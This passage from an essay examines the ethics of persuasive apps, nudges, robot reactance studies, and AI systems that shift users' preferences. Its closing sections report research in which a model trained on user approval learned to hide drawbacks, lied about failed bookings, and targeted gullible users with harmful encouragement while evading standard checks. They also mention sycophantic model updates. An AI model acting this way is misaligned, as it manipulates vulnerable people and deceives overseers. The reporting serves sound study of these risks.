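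Mele also criticizes the rationality condition for applying only to reflection on how the desire developed. Someone who took up smoking in 1950 because her doctor said it would calm her nerves may have reasoned well at the time, but that is a poor reason to treat her desire to smoke as authoritative now that she knows that smoking causes lung cancer. Mele adds that Christman said in correspondence that he wanted the condition to require minimal rationality in the present as well.

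The test is hard to apply in practice because it depends on what Daniel would think if he knew the full history of his desires, and he doesn't know it. An app could ask him why he wants to quit, but he might give a flattering reason rather than the real one.

### Which Daniel counts

Daniel set the goal on Sunday, resents it on Friday, and may be grateful for it in a year. The usual reason for siding with his Sunday decision is that he made it calmly and knew that evenings like Friday's would come. Mele gives the example of a sprinter who, after suffering spectators' pranks, has adopted a policy of ignoring shouts at the starting line unless she sees that her path is blocked. If a shout gives her a brief, weak desire not to start, that desire does not make her running less autonomous. Daniel's irritation may be similar. Mele allows that the case might be different if the sprinter judged it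 best not to run but could not stop herself from running.

On the other hand, Daniel knows things on Friday that he didn't know on Sunday, such as how miserable he is without cigarettes. The question of earlier and later selves is more familiar from dementia. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Dworkin whose theory is discussed above) considers whether a competent person who tries to control how others will treat him once he has dementia is exercising autonomy or acting paternalistically towards his later self. He assumes at first that it is autonomy. But a patient with severe dementia may be unable to understand the values behind the earlier instructions, whereas Daniel still understands on Friday why he wanted to quit, which makes it harder to justify overruling him.

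Waiting a year for his verdict may not help, because people often grow content with whatever happened. Whether he quits after the app's repeated prompting or deletes the app, he may be glad he did. His later approval is even weaker evidence if the app itself produced it.

### Binding oneself in advance

People who expect to be tempted can try to commit themselves beforehand. Wagner (2018), in *Doing Away with the Agential Bias*, mentions Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song. Wagner's other example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is an imagined Russian nobleman who promises to give away much of his wealth when he reaches a certain age, and asks his wife to hold him to it even if he has changed his mind by then.

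Wagner finds the nobleman's case less clear, because the older man may be just as rational as the younger one but have different values. Ulysses knew that the song would make him steer towards disaster, that it would not last long, and that he would want to be untied afterwards, once it was safe. Daniel on Friday could be like Ulysses or like the nobleman. He may have a craving that will pass in ten minutes, or he may have decided that he would rather smoke and accept the risk.

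Some online betting sites offer a modern version of the mast, a "panic button" that locks gamblers out of their accounts for a fixed period. Economist Robert Sugden's *‘Better off, as judged by themselves’* (2017) cites a news report that customers of one British firm with 2.7 million online users locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one in 900.

A lock on gambling is useful only if the gambler cannot undo it the moment he wants to bet. This conflicts with the common demand in the ethics of persuasive technology that users be able to withdraw at any time. Jacobs (2019) makes this demand in *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people*, because persuasive technology is meant to change people, who may then no longer accept its goal. She acknowledges a reviewer's point that easy withdrawal could make it harder for users to persist, but answers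 that designers should pursue persistence only once they are reasonably sure that users' consent is voluntary.

A delay could reconcile the two in many cases. On Sunday, Daniel might choose a setting that prevents him from cancelling the messages between eight in the evening and eight the next morning. If he still wants to cancel over breakfast on Saturday, the app should stop, because he is no longer in the situation he was guarding against. He has to choose the setting himself, and the delay has to be short. A twelve-hour delay protects him from a craving, but a two-year delay would put him in the nobleman's position. He should also be able to silence the phone immediately, for example at a funeral.

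### "As judged by themselves"

Economists have had a similar argument about nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented without removing any options. In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein say their proposals should make choosers better off, "as judged by themselves". Sugden notes that they explicitly contrast this with the judgment of the nudge's designer. This sounds like a requirement that people endorse the nudge's aim, but their judgments may change with the situation, which includes the nudge itself.

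Sunstein's *‘Better Off, as Judged by Themselves’* (2017), a reply to Sugden's criticism, distinguishes several cases. Sometimes people already have a clear preference, and the nudge gives them information or reminds them of something they have forgotten. Sometimes they have a self-control problem, like a student who drinks more than she means to, and the nudge helps her overcome it. Sometimes people would be content with the results of either of two different nudges, or the nudge itself shapes what they prefer afterwards.

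*Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences* (Collins, 2018) quotes an example of this last kind. An employer automatically enrols a woman in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she prefers it. If the employer had enrolled her in a more expensive plan, she would have preferred that one. Daniel's app might create the same problem if it offered a default goal. The default could be no cigarettes at all or five a day, and he might be equally happy with whichever of these defaults he was given, so the designer could not use his judgment to choose between them.

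Sugden objects that *Nudge* depends on people having settled inner preferences, which they would reveal if they were fully informed and free of psychological error. He calls these latent preferences and thinks there is no psychological basis for believing in them. In *How Hayekian is Sunstein's behavioral economics*, he says the theory assumes a disembodied "inner rational agent" who deals with the world through an error-prone psychological "shell". *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), by Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, develops this criticism at length.

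If Sugden is right, we cannot find out what Daniel really wants by discounting the effects of the beer, the friend and the craving. On Sunday he was thinking about his lungs and on Friday about his friends, and neither day offered a neutral setting that would reveal his true preference.

Sunstein replied that it is "psychologically fine" to suppose that people have prior preferences which they fail to satisfy because of bias or missing information. He accepted that when people's preferences really do depend on the nudge, somebody has to look directly at their welfare. He gave the example of Thomas, a patient whose view of an operation depends on whether the doctor stresses its benefits or its risks, and who will be happy with his decision either way. Sugden answered that Thomas may not stay happy. Shortly before the operation, he might look at a website that stresses the risks and wish he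 had refused.

Sugden's argument seems stronger where preferences depend on context. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, agrees that the standard in *Nudge* conflicts with the finding that people lack a stable ranking of their options. But Sugden also accepts that "as judged by themselves" makes sense for people who acknowledge a self-control problem. These people have a continuing preference that they sometimes feel unable to act on. If Daniel takes the cigarette thinking "I shouldn't, but I can't help it", he is one of them, and also one of Frankfurt's unwilling addicts. If he thinks "life is short", he may no longer have that preference.

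Sunstein and Sugden also disagree about how common such people are. Sunstein ran an online survey that asked whether respondents had any self-control problem, large or small, in any part of their lives. Sugden objects that this test is very easy to meet, and that the question's opening words, "Many people believe", are themselves a nudge. He would rather count how many people use tools such as the panic button, though he concedes that he has not explored the data. That count may understate the problem, since the gamblers who most need the button may be the least likely to press it.

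Sunstein's position leaves room for overruling people. He calls their own judgments the "lodestar", but adds that the lodestar is really welfare, and that people's judgments are a good but imperfect test of it. Sugden suggests a rule requiring designers to follow people's judgments, with the reliability of those judgments as a reason for it. Sunstein did not adopt this rule, and in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2020) he recommends only a working presumption in favour of respecting people's choices.

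### Wagner on apps as part of the user's will

Wagner thinks that some health apps are not paternalistic. He uses Gerald Dworkin's definition, under which a person acts paternalistically by interfering with someone else's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, for their own good. This normally involves two people, but Wagner argues that there may be only one when an app serves a goal its user has set.

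Wagner relies on the "extended mind" thesis of the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers. They hold that a process outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head. On this view, directions stored on someone's phone can be among her beliefs. Joseph Heath and Joel Anderson extend the idea to willpower, since people also use their surroundings to help them carry out their decisions. Wagner concludes that an app can be a "volitional aid", a part of the user's will that runs on a phone.

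Wagner describes obeying an app as a form of self-government. He distinguishes small decisions, such as what to have for lunch, from large ones, such as whether to improve one's diet. Someone who has made the large decision may let the app make the small ones and be more autonomous overall. Psychologists have found that plans of the form "if this happens, I will do that" help people act on their goals, and an app can supply the reminder at the right moment. Someone quitting smoking, for example, might plan to say "I've quit" whenever they are offered a cigarette. Spahn had recommended that the persuasion eventually end, but Wagner sees no need for this, because a person can keep using an aid for as long as it helps.

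Wagner admits that both theses about extended minds and wills are hotly disputed, but his conclusion may not need them. Sugden points out that we don't usually call a car mechanic paternalistic, because we hired the mechanic, and the same could be true of an app that someone has chosen for a purpose. This weaker argument also better explains Daniel's swearing on Friday night, since he can be annoyed with an assistant he hired and can dismiss it. It is hard to say what he would be swearing at if the app were literally part of his will.

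On either version, the argument covers only goals that users set for themselves. Wagner says that an insurance company's app, built to cut costs by persuading policyholders to quit smoking, might well be paternalistic, because the company is imposing its will through the app. Daniel might not be able to tell that app from his own, because both would send him the same messages.

The large goal also leaves much for the designer to decide. In Wagner's main example, an app reads the cafeteria menu and recommends the salad. If the user has fish and chips instead, the app takes away some of his points and informs his friends. Wagner concedes that the calculation behind the recommendation is too complex for the user to follow fully. A user who decides to eat better has not agreed to have his lunch reported to his friends, so he would have to accept that feature separately. Wagner himself cites evidence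 that changes in behaviour last longer when people's motivation is their own than when they are avoiding punishment or guilt.

### When a user endorses an aim that harms her

Jacobs describes Elisa, a woman in her early twenties with exercise bulimia, an eating disorder in which people exercise compulsively to burn off calories. Elisa uses MyFitnessPal, an app that counts calories and lets users set weight goals. It advises her on reaching her goal, rewards her with badges, and lets her compare herself with other users. She wants to lose weight and the app helps her do it, which makes her disorder worse.

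Elisa is an imagined case, but Jacobs bases it on research by Levinson and colleagues, who found that many people with eating disorders use the app and think it contributes to their symptoms. This finding is evidence of what users perceive, but it doesn't show how much harm the app causes. Jacobs also quotes people with eating disorders from a press interview, one of whom said that seeing how far she had gone made her want to fast more.

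Jacobs proposes that designers ask users to consent separately to an app's goals, its methods of persuasion, the kinds of messages it sends, and its use of their data. Elisa could knowingly consent to all four. She could also have a wholehearted second-order volition to lose weight, which would meet Frankfurt's condition. Christman's test might identify the problem, because Elisa's self-worth depends heavily on what others think of her, and she believes they will accept her only if she meets certain ideals of beauty. If she saw how that belief had shaped her desire to lose weight, she might reject the desire. But she might also stand by it while the app continued to make her ill.

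A user can endorse an aim without having an interest in it, that is, without it being good for her. Losing weight is bad for Elisa, although she wants to do it. Quitting would be good for Daniel's health even if he had never wanted to quit. For this reason, Jacobs treats a user's interests and her autonomy as separate concerns and requires persuasive technology to respect both.

Sunstein and Sugden would probably advise the app's designers differently. Sunstein holds that people's judgments are only a test of their welfare, so the designers could set Elisa's judgment aside because the test gives the wrong answer in her case. Sugden proposes that designers must follow users' own judgments, so before overriding hers they would need to show that her disorder prevents her from judging at all. The app could hide the badges and comparisons from users who show signs of an eating disorder, or refuse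 to accept a target below a healthy weight. Elisa might agree to the first change, since she can want to lose weight without wanting to compete. The second would overrule a goal she endorses, so it would need a justification other than her endorsement.

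## What happens when machine and user want different things

Elisa's calorie counter harmed her by helping her do what she wanted. The more familiar worry is machines that press people to do something they don't want to do. People can ignore such a machine or give in to it, but some get angry and do the opposite. Psychologists have studied this defiance since the 1960s, and more recently have provoked it with robots and chatbots.

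### Reactance

The American psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of psychological reactance in 1966. Schumpe and Leander (2025) explain in *Rebels for a reason* that Brehm saw reactance as a motivation to restore a threatened freedom.

Suppose a woman is about to wash her sheets at 60 degrees when a robot next to the machine tells her that she must choose 30. She believes she is free to choose the temperature, and the order threatens that freedom. She gets annoyed and thinks of objections, such as that a cool wash won't get rid of germs. Then she takes the freedom back by washing at 60, or even at 90. If she had been in a launderette whose machines have only one setting, she would not have thought of the temperature as hers to choose, so she would have had less freedom to defend.

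Restrictions can also make the forbidden option more attractive. Schumpe and Leander cite research in which age limits on video games made the games more appealing to the young people they were meant to protect.

Researchers have found it hard to measure reactance directly. They mostly infer it from people's anger and the counter-arguments they think of, which has led some to doubt that it is a motivation at all. Reactance tends to be stronger just before a restriction takes effect than afterwards, so it does not simply grow with the amount of freedom lost. One explanation, based on Brehm's later work, is that people put little effort into resisting what they cannot change. If this holds for cars, drivers may be angrier at an accelerator that pushes back than at a speed limiter they have never been able to override, even though the limiter leaves them less freedom.

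### A robot beside a washing machine

Roubroeks, Ham and Midden (2010), in *The Dominant Robot*, put people in roughly the position of the woman with the sheets. Participants programmed a washing machine while a robot gave them advice, which was mildly threatening for some and highly threatening for others. "Threatening" means that the advice threatened the listener's freedom to decide, so a command can be threatening without any hint of harm. The robot also expressed a goal that either matched the participant's own or clashed with it.

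The highly threatening advice produced more reactance than the mild advice, and participants were angriest when it came from a robot whose goal conflicted with their own. Highly threatening advice also led to more attempts to restore the threatened freedom, for instance by going against the advice. Reactance explained only part of this effect. Someone might also disregard a bossy robot without being angry, because she thinks it is a bad adviser. Babel, Kraus and Baumann (2021) summarise the experiment in *Development and Testing of Psychological Conflict Resolution Strategies for Assertive Robots* and report that the threats did not make people more compliant.

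A harsh method and an unwelcome aim seem to make each other worse, and people may tolerate blunt reminders better when they share the goal. But the participants could react to the clash only because the robot told them its goal, and commercial systems seldom disclose theirs. The shopper in the clothing shop, for instance, would have little reason to resent the robot's suggestion of a blue shirt unless it told her the blue ones weren't selling.

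The same researchers then tested whether it matters how much the adviser resembles a social being. In an online experiment, people read energy-saving advice for a washing machine either as text alone, with a still picture of a robot, or with a short film of the robot. Both the picture and the film produced more reactance than the text alone.

*The influence of social cues in persuasive social robots on psychological reactance* (2018) describes a laboratory experiment that compared an artificial agent that was not a robot with two versions of a talking robot. The simpler version had a human-like face and blinked. The other also moved its head, changed its facial expression and spoke with emotion. The robot with more social cues provoked more reactance, especially among people who felt involved in the task.

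The evidence on social cues is mixed. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, mention a study of dietary advice in which commands caused more reactance as text than when they came from a robot with non-verbal cues. *A persuasive robot to stimulate energy conservation* reports two experiments with a simulated washing machine in which a robot's social feedback changed behaviour more than factual feedback did. A robot that behaves more like a person may therefore annoy people more when it gives orders, yet still be better at getting them to save energy. If so, a company that looked only at its energy figures could easily miss the annoyance.

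### When the robot has the better case

Reasonable people differ on how hot to wash sheets. Kim, Wen and colleagues gave a robot an aim that is much harder to dispute, which was to stop people from cheating. In three studies, 1,693 participants had to choose between acting honestly and cheating. Beforehand, the robot either gave no advice or urged them to be honest. It based the advice on one of three ethical theories: deontology, which stresses rules; virtue ethics, which stresses character; or Confucian role ethics, which stresses the duties of one's role.

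The researchers found no sign that any of this advice reduced cheating. Introducing the robot as a machine with moral capacity did not help either. Participants who saw more moral capacity in the robot were more likely to cheat, which the researchers interpret as reactance. This link was unexpected and is only a correlation, so something else about these participants could explain both their view of the robot and their cheating.

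Advice can also fail without backfiring. Many participants may have felt no threat to their freedom and just taken the money. In a related experiment, people could win small bonuses by lying about a virtual die roll. Advice that appealed to their role in a community reduced cheating when a human gave it, though the result was near the threshold of statistical significance. None of the advice reduced cheating when a robot gave it.

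These experiments are a reminder that the user is not always right when a user and a machine disagree. Someone who wants to cheat may sincerely resent a robot's lecture about honesty, but that resentment is no reason to abandon honesty as an aim.

### Robots that want people out of the way

A robot can also compete with people for space. Babel and colleagues studied cleaning robots that needed people to make way for them, in a train station and in a home. They tested 15 strategies in two online experiments, with 61 and 93 participants. Friendly and neutral strategies, such as explaining why the robot needed the space, were more acceptable and more effective than negative ones. Some negative strategies, including threats and commands, led to reactance and fear.

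*A Robot Jumping the Queue* (Babel, Welsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a later experiment with a sharper conflict. The 335 participants watched first-person videos and were asked to imagine that they were short of time, carrying heavy shopping and waiting for a small lift when a robot arrived with a food delivery. The lift had room for only one of them. Some participants had read that the robot would give way to humans, and others that it was programmed to be dominant. The robot then either asked politely to go first or demanded it, adding that the food would get cold. Participants who let it go ahead had to wait 30 seconds. In some versions, the robot took the lift whatever the participant had decided.

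When the robot made no request, 34% to 48% of each group were willing to let it go first. When it made a request, 50% to 83% were willing. Willingness was highest among people who expected a dominant robot and then heard it ask politely. Commands caused more reactance than polite requests, but the difference in people's willingness to give way was not statistically significant.

Among people who expected the robot to wait and then saw it go first, those who had wanted the lift for themselves had higher average reactance scores than those who had agreed to give way. The averages were 5.60 and 2.43 after a polite request, and 5.48 and 3.13 after a command. Politeness helped a little with people who had already agreed, but it made almost no difference to people whose wishes the robot overrode. The comparison is weakened because participants sorted themselves into these groups, and people who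 dislike robots may be both less willing to give up the lift and quicker to get angry.

Babel and colleagues suggest that people may need to change what they expect of service robots, perhaps to the point of seeing them as equals. That might well reduce conflict at the lift, but the robot has no stake in the dinner, so the person with the shopping is really in conflict with the restaurant and the customer upstairs. Getting her used to dominant robots would make her more likely to step aside without showing that hot food should come before heavy bags. Babel and colleagues themselves say that people should perhaps always be able to refuse a robot's request without fearing consequences such as shame.

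### Chatbots that correct people

Cox and colleagues tested a chatbot that tries to talk people out of something they have just said they will do. Each of the 158 participants, all in the United States, imagined being in two situations. In one, a person with high blood pressure has decided to eat more healthily but intends to have a large fast-food meal tonight. The participant typed this intention, and a chatbot built on GPT-4o replied with a correction.

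The researchers gave the chatbot a target behaviour and one of three styles. The direct style told the person flatly what not to do and what to do instead. The polite style made a suggestion. In the third style, "verbal leakage", the chatbot seemed to let a blunt criticism slip out and then hurriedly softened it. The first three columns of numbers are average ratings on a 1-to-7 scale, and the last is the share of answers in which people said they would change their behaviour.

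| Style in Cox and colleagues | Anger | Threat to freedom | Persuasiveness | Would change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 2.45 | 2.75 | 2.62 | 11% |
| Polite | 1.73 | 2.00 | 3.44 | 33% |
| Verbal leakage | 2.39 | 2.83 | 3.00 | 22% |

Even the direct chatbot made most people only slightly angry. All three versions had the same target behaviours, so the differences must come from how the chatbot put things, though perhaps not from tone alone. The researchers told the direct version that it didn't need to give reasons, while the other two were free to mention, for example, that a salad would be healthier. The last column also depends on what people said they would do in an imagined situation.

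In the comments, one participant wrote that the direct chatbot made them want to watch television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct". Much like Daniel swearing at his phone outside the pub, this person wanted to defy advice they accepted as right.

Other participants objected to the subject. One felt that the chatbot "had no place in pushing me to vote or not", and politer wording might not have resolved that complaint. On average, people found the direct chatbot less persuasive on matters that affect society, such as voting and saving water, than on their own diet, sleep and spending. Pavey et al. (2021) offer a possible reason: they found that people react more strongly against being told what not to do than what to do, and that this depended partly on how legitimate they thought the request was. People may accept that a personal assistant has some right to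 comment on their bedtime but not on their vote.

In a 2026 experiment reported in *Knowledge is power?*, Vonschallen, Thür and colleagues gave a chatbot an aim unrelated to what was good for the user, although the things it recommended were sensible. The 113 participants divided imaginary resources among three options, for example six hours of exercise among cardio, strength and flexibility training. The chatbot then argued for whichever option the person had given the least, so someone who gave flexibility only half an hour would hear the case for flexibility. Participants could then change how they had divided the resources.

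Some versions of the chatbot had details about the subject, such as what each training plan contained. Others had information about the participant, including a questionnaire score for how readily they conform. The researchers instructed these versions to use the personal information only implicitly, so that they would not seem intrusive. The results partly supported the idea that both kinds of information make a chatbot more persuasive, and that they do so by improving people's attitudes to the chatbot and its messages.

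The experiment was small, and the researchers had to exclude 47 of the 160 people who completed it. More flexibility training might also have helped some participants. But the chatbot would have argued just as readily for the option that suited them least, and they could not have recognised this from their warmer feelings towards it.

### Anger as a warning sign

A designer who learns that users resent a machine has reason to investigate, but can't yet tell what is wrong. The participant who wanted to spite the algorithm objected to the chatbot's manner, and the one who didn't want to hear about voting objected to its aim. The would-be cheats may have objected to an aim that was sound. It would help to ask users what they object to, because the designer needs to change the wording in the first case, but may need to drop the aim in the second and may not need to change anything in the third.

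The designer learns even less from users who are content. They may share the machine's aim, be unaware of it, or like the machine too much to question it. Users liked the flattering ChatGPT update in early trials, and Elisa collects her badges gladly. Designers therefore have reason to check a machine's aim when users feel a conflict with it, but little reason to stop checking when users feel none.

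Designers can also remove the anger without resolving the conflict. The polite chatbot made people less angry than the direct one while steering them towards the same behaviour. A company that treats complaints as a fault in the wording could keep rewriting its messages until the complaints stop, without serving its users any better. It would be better to do as Schumpe and Leander recommend and offer people another way to reach the goal they already have. The woman with the sheets wants them free of germs because her child is sick. An energy adviser could accept the hot wash and suggest that she dry the sheets on a line instead of in the dryer. She would get clean sheets and have much less to be angry about, and the electricity company would get some of its saving.

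Most of the experiments are brief and artificial, so it is hard to say how often any of this happens in ordinary life. *A Systematic Review of Experimental Work on Persuasive Social Robots* (Liu, Tetteroo and Markopoulos, 2022) covered 60 studies published by August 2019. More than half had fewer than 20 participants, and 87% took place in a laboratory. About two thirds used artificial tasks, such as making a drink for an alien. Only two field studies looked at persuasion over a longer period, one for six weeks and the other for six months. The newer experiments on lifts and chatbots have more participants, but these people reacted to a video or an imagined situation, usually once or twice.

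Longer studies could find that users' reactions improve or worsen over time. People might get used to a washing machine that gives them orders, or a reminder that was mildly irritating at first might become unbearable within a month. Outside the laboratory, the angriest users can also delete the app, so a company that surveys its users after a year will hear mainly from those who never minded. To learn what the others objected to, the company would have to ask the people who left.

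## When the machine changes what its user endorses

A company that surveys its users after a year may find that those who stayed like the product more than they did at first. The product may have improved, or the users may have come to want what it offers. If the product changed what they want, their approval is weak evidence that it serves them well. Justifying the change by their approval alone would be circular, because the change helped produce that approval.

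*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, whom an AI system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob now wants the system never to show him such things, even if he later comes to like them, but once he was a conspiracy theorist he would want it always to show them, even if he later lost interest. If we ask him afterwards, he will probably be grateful for the change. But his gratitude is evidence that the change was good only if his new outlook is sound, which is the question we were trying to answer. If we judged influence by whether people approved of it afterwards, more thorough indoctrination would pass more easily.

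Frankfurt's account would ask whether Bob wants to be moved by his taste for conspiracies. This doesn't obviously help, because influence can shape that second-order desire too. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman describes a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she had no such disobedient desires. Friedman thinks she may be more autonomous if she sides with her desire not to wash them, because her upbringing has distorted what she endorses on reflection.

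### Sour grapes

The problem is much older than recommender systems. In Aesop's fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour grapes*, Elster (1983) uses the term "adaptive preference" for a preference that, like the fox's, has adjusted to what is available. He raises a difficulty for utilitarians with the fable, since they judge arrangements by how well they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox seems to do him no harm, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them because he believed he couldn't have them, so his indifference is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

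Now suppose the owner of the vineyard talked the fox out of liking grapes. The owner's appeal to the fox's preferences would be even weaker, because he would have created the preferences he was citing in his favour. A company is in a similar position if its app gives people a taste for what the company sells.

Elster thinks that deliberately adapting one's preferences to one's circumstances, which he calls character planning, can be good for autonomy. For example, a violinist who realises that she will never be a soloist might teach herself to love playing in a quartet. It is hard to say exactly how she differs from the fox, and *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) finds that Elster draws the distinction in several ways that don't coincide. One is that the fox's preference changes unconsciously. But people also become hungry and sleepy without deciding to, and nobody thinks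 this threatens their autonomy.

Colburn's answer is that adaptive preferences depend on covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains the preference. The fox could hardly keep thinking the grapes were sour if he saw that he thought so only because they were out of reach, but the violinist can know why she took up quartets and still enjoy them. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) is more lenient. It argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and uses the person's own appraisal to separate the good from the bad. That seems reasonable for the violinist, but the test becomes circular again whenever a machine can shape the appraisal too.

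A rule forbidding machines to change preferences at all would, if applied to people, condemn most teachers and therapists. A boy who finds Bach dull at nine may love him at fourteen because a teacher kept putting the pieces in front of him. A man who avoids all company may see a therapist in the hope of coming to enjoy it. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be the main thing educational assistants and therapy chatbots have to offer. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, holds that AI systems can go wrong both by causing illegitimate changes in people's values and by preventing legitimate ones. A recommender system also could not follow the rule strictly, since it has to recommend something, and whatever it shows will have some effect.

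### Ten evenings of reading or videos

If some changes are acceptable and others are not, it would be convenient to have a formula that tells them apart. Carroll and colleagues looked for one. They began with the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of a system that acts step by step. The model consists of:

- a set of states, or situations the system can be in;
- a set of actions;
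- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state after an action;
- a reward function, which scores every step.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total score.

Carroll and colleagues replace the usual model's single fixed reward function with a family of reward functions, one for each condition θ that the person's mind could be in. This condition includes preferences, beliefs and moods. The transition rule gives the next θ as well as the next state, so the system's actions can change how the person will score its later actions.

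Suppose an app suggests how Ruth should spend her evenings. At first she values an evening of reading at 5 and an evening of videos at 3. If the app leaves her alone, she reads, and her values stay the same. If it steers her to videos, then after the first evening she values reading at 2 and videos at 8, and she keeps those values. Write R(θ, a) for the score that values θ give to action a. There are at least three ways to add up ten evenings:

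| Values that do the scoring | Total | Ten evenings of reading, no steering | Ten evenings of videos |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Those she had at the start | Σ R(θ_start, a) | 50 | 30 |
| Those she holds each evening | Σ R(θ_now, a) | 50 | 75 |
| Those she has at the end | Σ R(θ_end, a) | 50 | 80 |

The 75 is 3 for the first evening, when she still has her old values, plus 8 for each of the other nine. Reading scores higher by her initial values, but videos score higher by the other two methods, so a designer who knew all these numbers still wouldn't know what the app should do. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best by all the values the person could come to have.

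Comparing scores across changed values assumes that a point means the same under both sets of values. In the first row, both scores come from Ruth's old values. The other two rows compare a score based on her old values with scores based mostly or entirely on her new ones, and she may simply have become more generous with points.

Carroll and colleagues give an example of how badly this can go. A person at first scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, she scores the same options at 25 and 20. She prefers being left alone both before and after the change. But a system that maximizes the total of the scores she gives at each step will act against that preference at every step except the last, because she scores both options higher once influenced.

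The result also depends on how far ahead the app plans. If it plans only one evening ahead and uses the values Ruth holds that evening, steering her to videos lowers the score by 2 points. If it plans two evenings ahead, steering her to videos scores 11 and reading scores 10. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases with two sets of values and a change that cannot be undone. If the person's average score can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a system that adds up current scores gets a higher total by causing the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

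Making systems short-sighted only partly solves the problem. Even a single evening of videos scores 8 by the values she ends up with, while reading scores 5. A short-sighted system also misses harm that arrives later. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but later loses the site some trust, so a system that plans further ahead may avoid it.

### Eight standards for judging the app

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for judging a policy. This is how they apply to Ruth:

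| Standard in Carroll and colleagues | What counts | For Ruth | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time | The values she holds each evening | Videos | Rewards changing her |
| Final | The values she ends up with | Videos | Ignores what she wanted before |
| Initial | The values she started with | Reading | Can hold her to values she might outgrow |
| Natural shifts | The values she would have had without the app | Reading | Gives up on improving her values beyond that |
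| Constrained real-time | Current values, provided the app leaves their development alone | Reading | Forbids useful influence |
| Myopic | Tonight's score only | Reading | Can still reward quick influence |
| Privileged | One set of values, chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| Unambiguous desirability | All the values she could have, none of which may do worse than with no app | Reading | Often permits nothing |

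The real-time and final standards give the app a reason to change Ruth, and both resemble methods in use. A recommender system that learns from clicks over time roughly follows the real-time standard, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a chatbot on ratings of finished replies is closer to the final standard, since people rate a reply after it has affected them. These matches are loose because the methods pool feedback from many people and don't model changes in values.

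The initial standard doesn't stop a system from influencing people, although it looks safer. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would be unhappy as one. His AI assistant should push him into poetry if it is judged by his initial values, and it should keep him there even after he has come to hate it. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his values, it should keep him one under the same standard. Checking his values again every year wouldn't help, because he would ask for more of the same.

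The strictest standards have the opposite fault. The constrained standard rules out any effect on how Ruth's values develop, so an app could not get her interested in music, even if she was later grateful. Unambiguous desirability allows some influence. Carroll and colleagues imagine Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher would all agree that remaining stuck is the worst outcome, so an assistant may push Taylor toward either career. But the standard doesn't determine which, and a cookery school that paid for the assistant would want Taylor to become a cook.

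A deeper reason to doubt any formula of this kind is that people can judge two cases differently when the numbers are the same. Suppose Ruth is choosing between dozing on the sofa, which she at first values at 5, and practising the piano, which she at first values at 3. After one evening of practice, she values them at 2 and 8. The numbers are the same as before, but many people would now side with the app. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by comparing Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone until an AI trainer nudges her to exercise. Afterwards she is glad of the nudges. Her case is mathematically identical to Bob's, so a standard that uses only the numbers must treat the trainer and the conspiracy feed alike.

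Carroll and colleagues concede that people in the model cannot directly score a change from one set of values to another, which might be an important omission. If Ruth could say that she would hate to become someone who never reads, that would be useful to know. But the new Ruth might not hate it at all, so we would still have to decide whose judgment to use.

### What happens when approval trains the machine

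An early experiment suggests that systems can find these incentives without anyone pointing them out. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small language model already trained to behave safely and trained it further to win approval from simulated users. Other language models played these users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

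In one setting, a user who was unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, asked the model for advice. Users who tried it enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead. This is close to Ruth's case, because the model gained approval by changing the person who gave it. Williams and colleagues admit that the setup is unrealistic.

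In another setting, which resembled therapy, only some of the simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging things like drug use. Background information suggested that these users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage such behaviour, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It did so even when the background information did not say that they were gullible. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't detect the difference.

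The remedies worked unevenly. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training examples did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three quarters of them, but it did improve the model's test scores. In a third setting, where the model had lied to users about failed bookings, the researchers used another model to filter out harmful conversations before training. The lying stopped, but the model began talking people out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

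The experiment used only simulated users, some of them designed to be easy to exploit. It shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but it can't show how often that happens in commercial products. Williams and colleagues cite Wen et al. (2024), in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the people who rated their answers to factual and coding questions. In April 2025, an OpenAI update that made ChatGPT flatter its users showed that approval ratings could help push a commercial product towards a goal nobody had specified, though there is no evidence that it singled out susceptible users.

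The best evidence so far from real conversations is about Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, or in which people handed over their value judgments or actions that ought to express their values.

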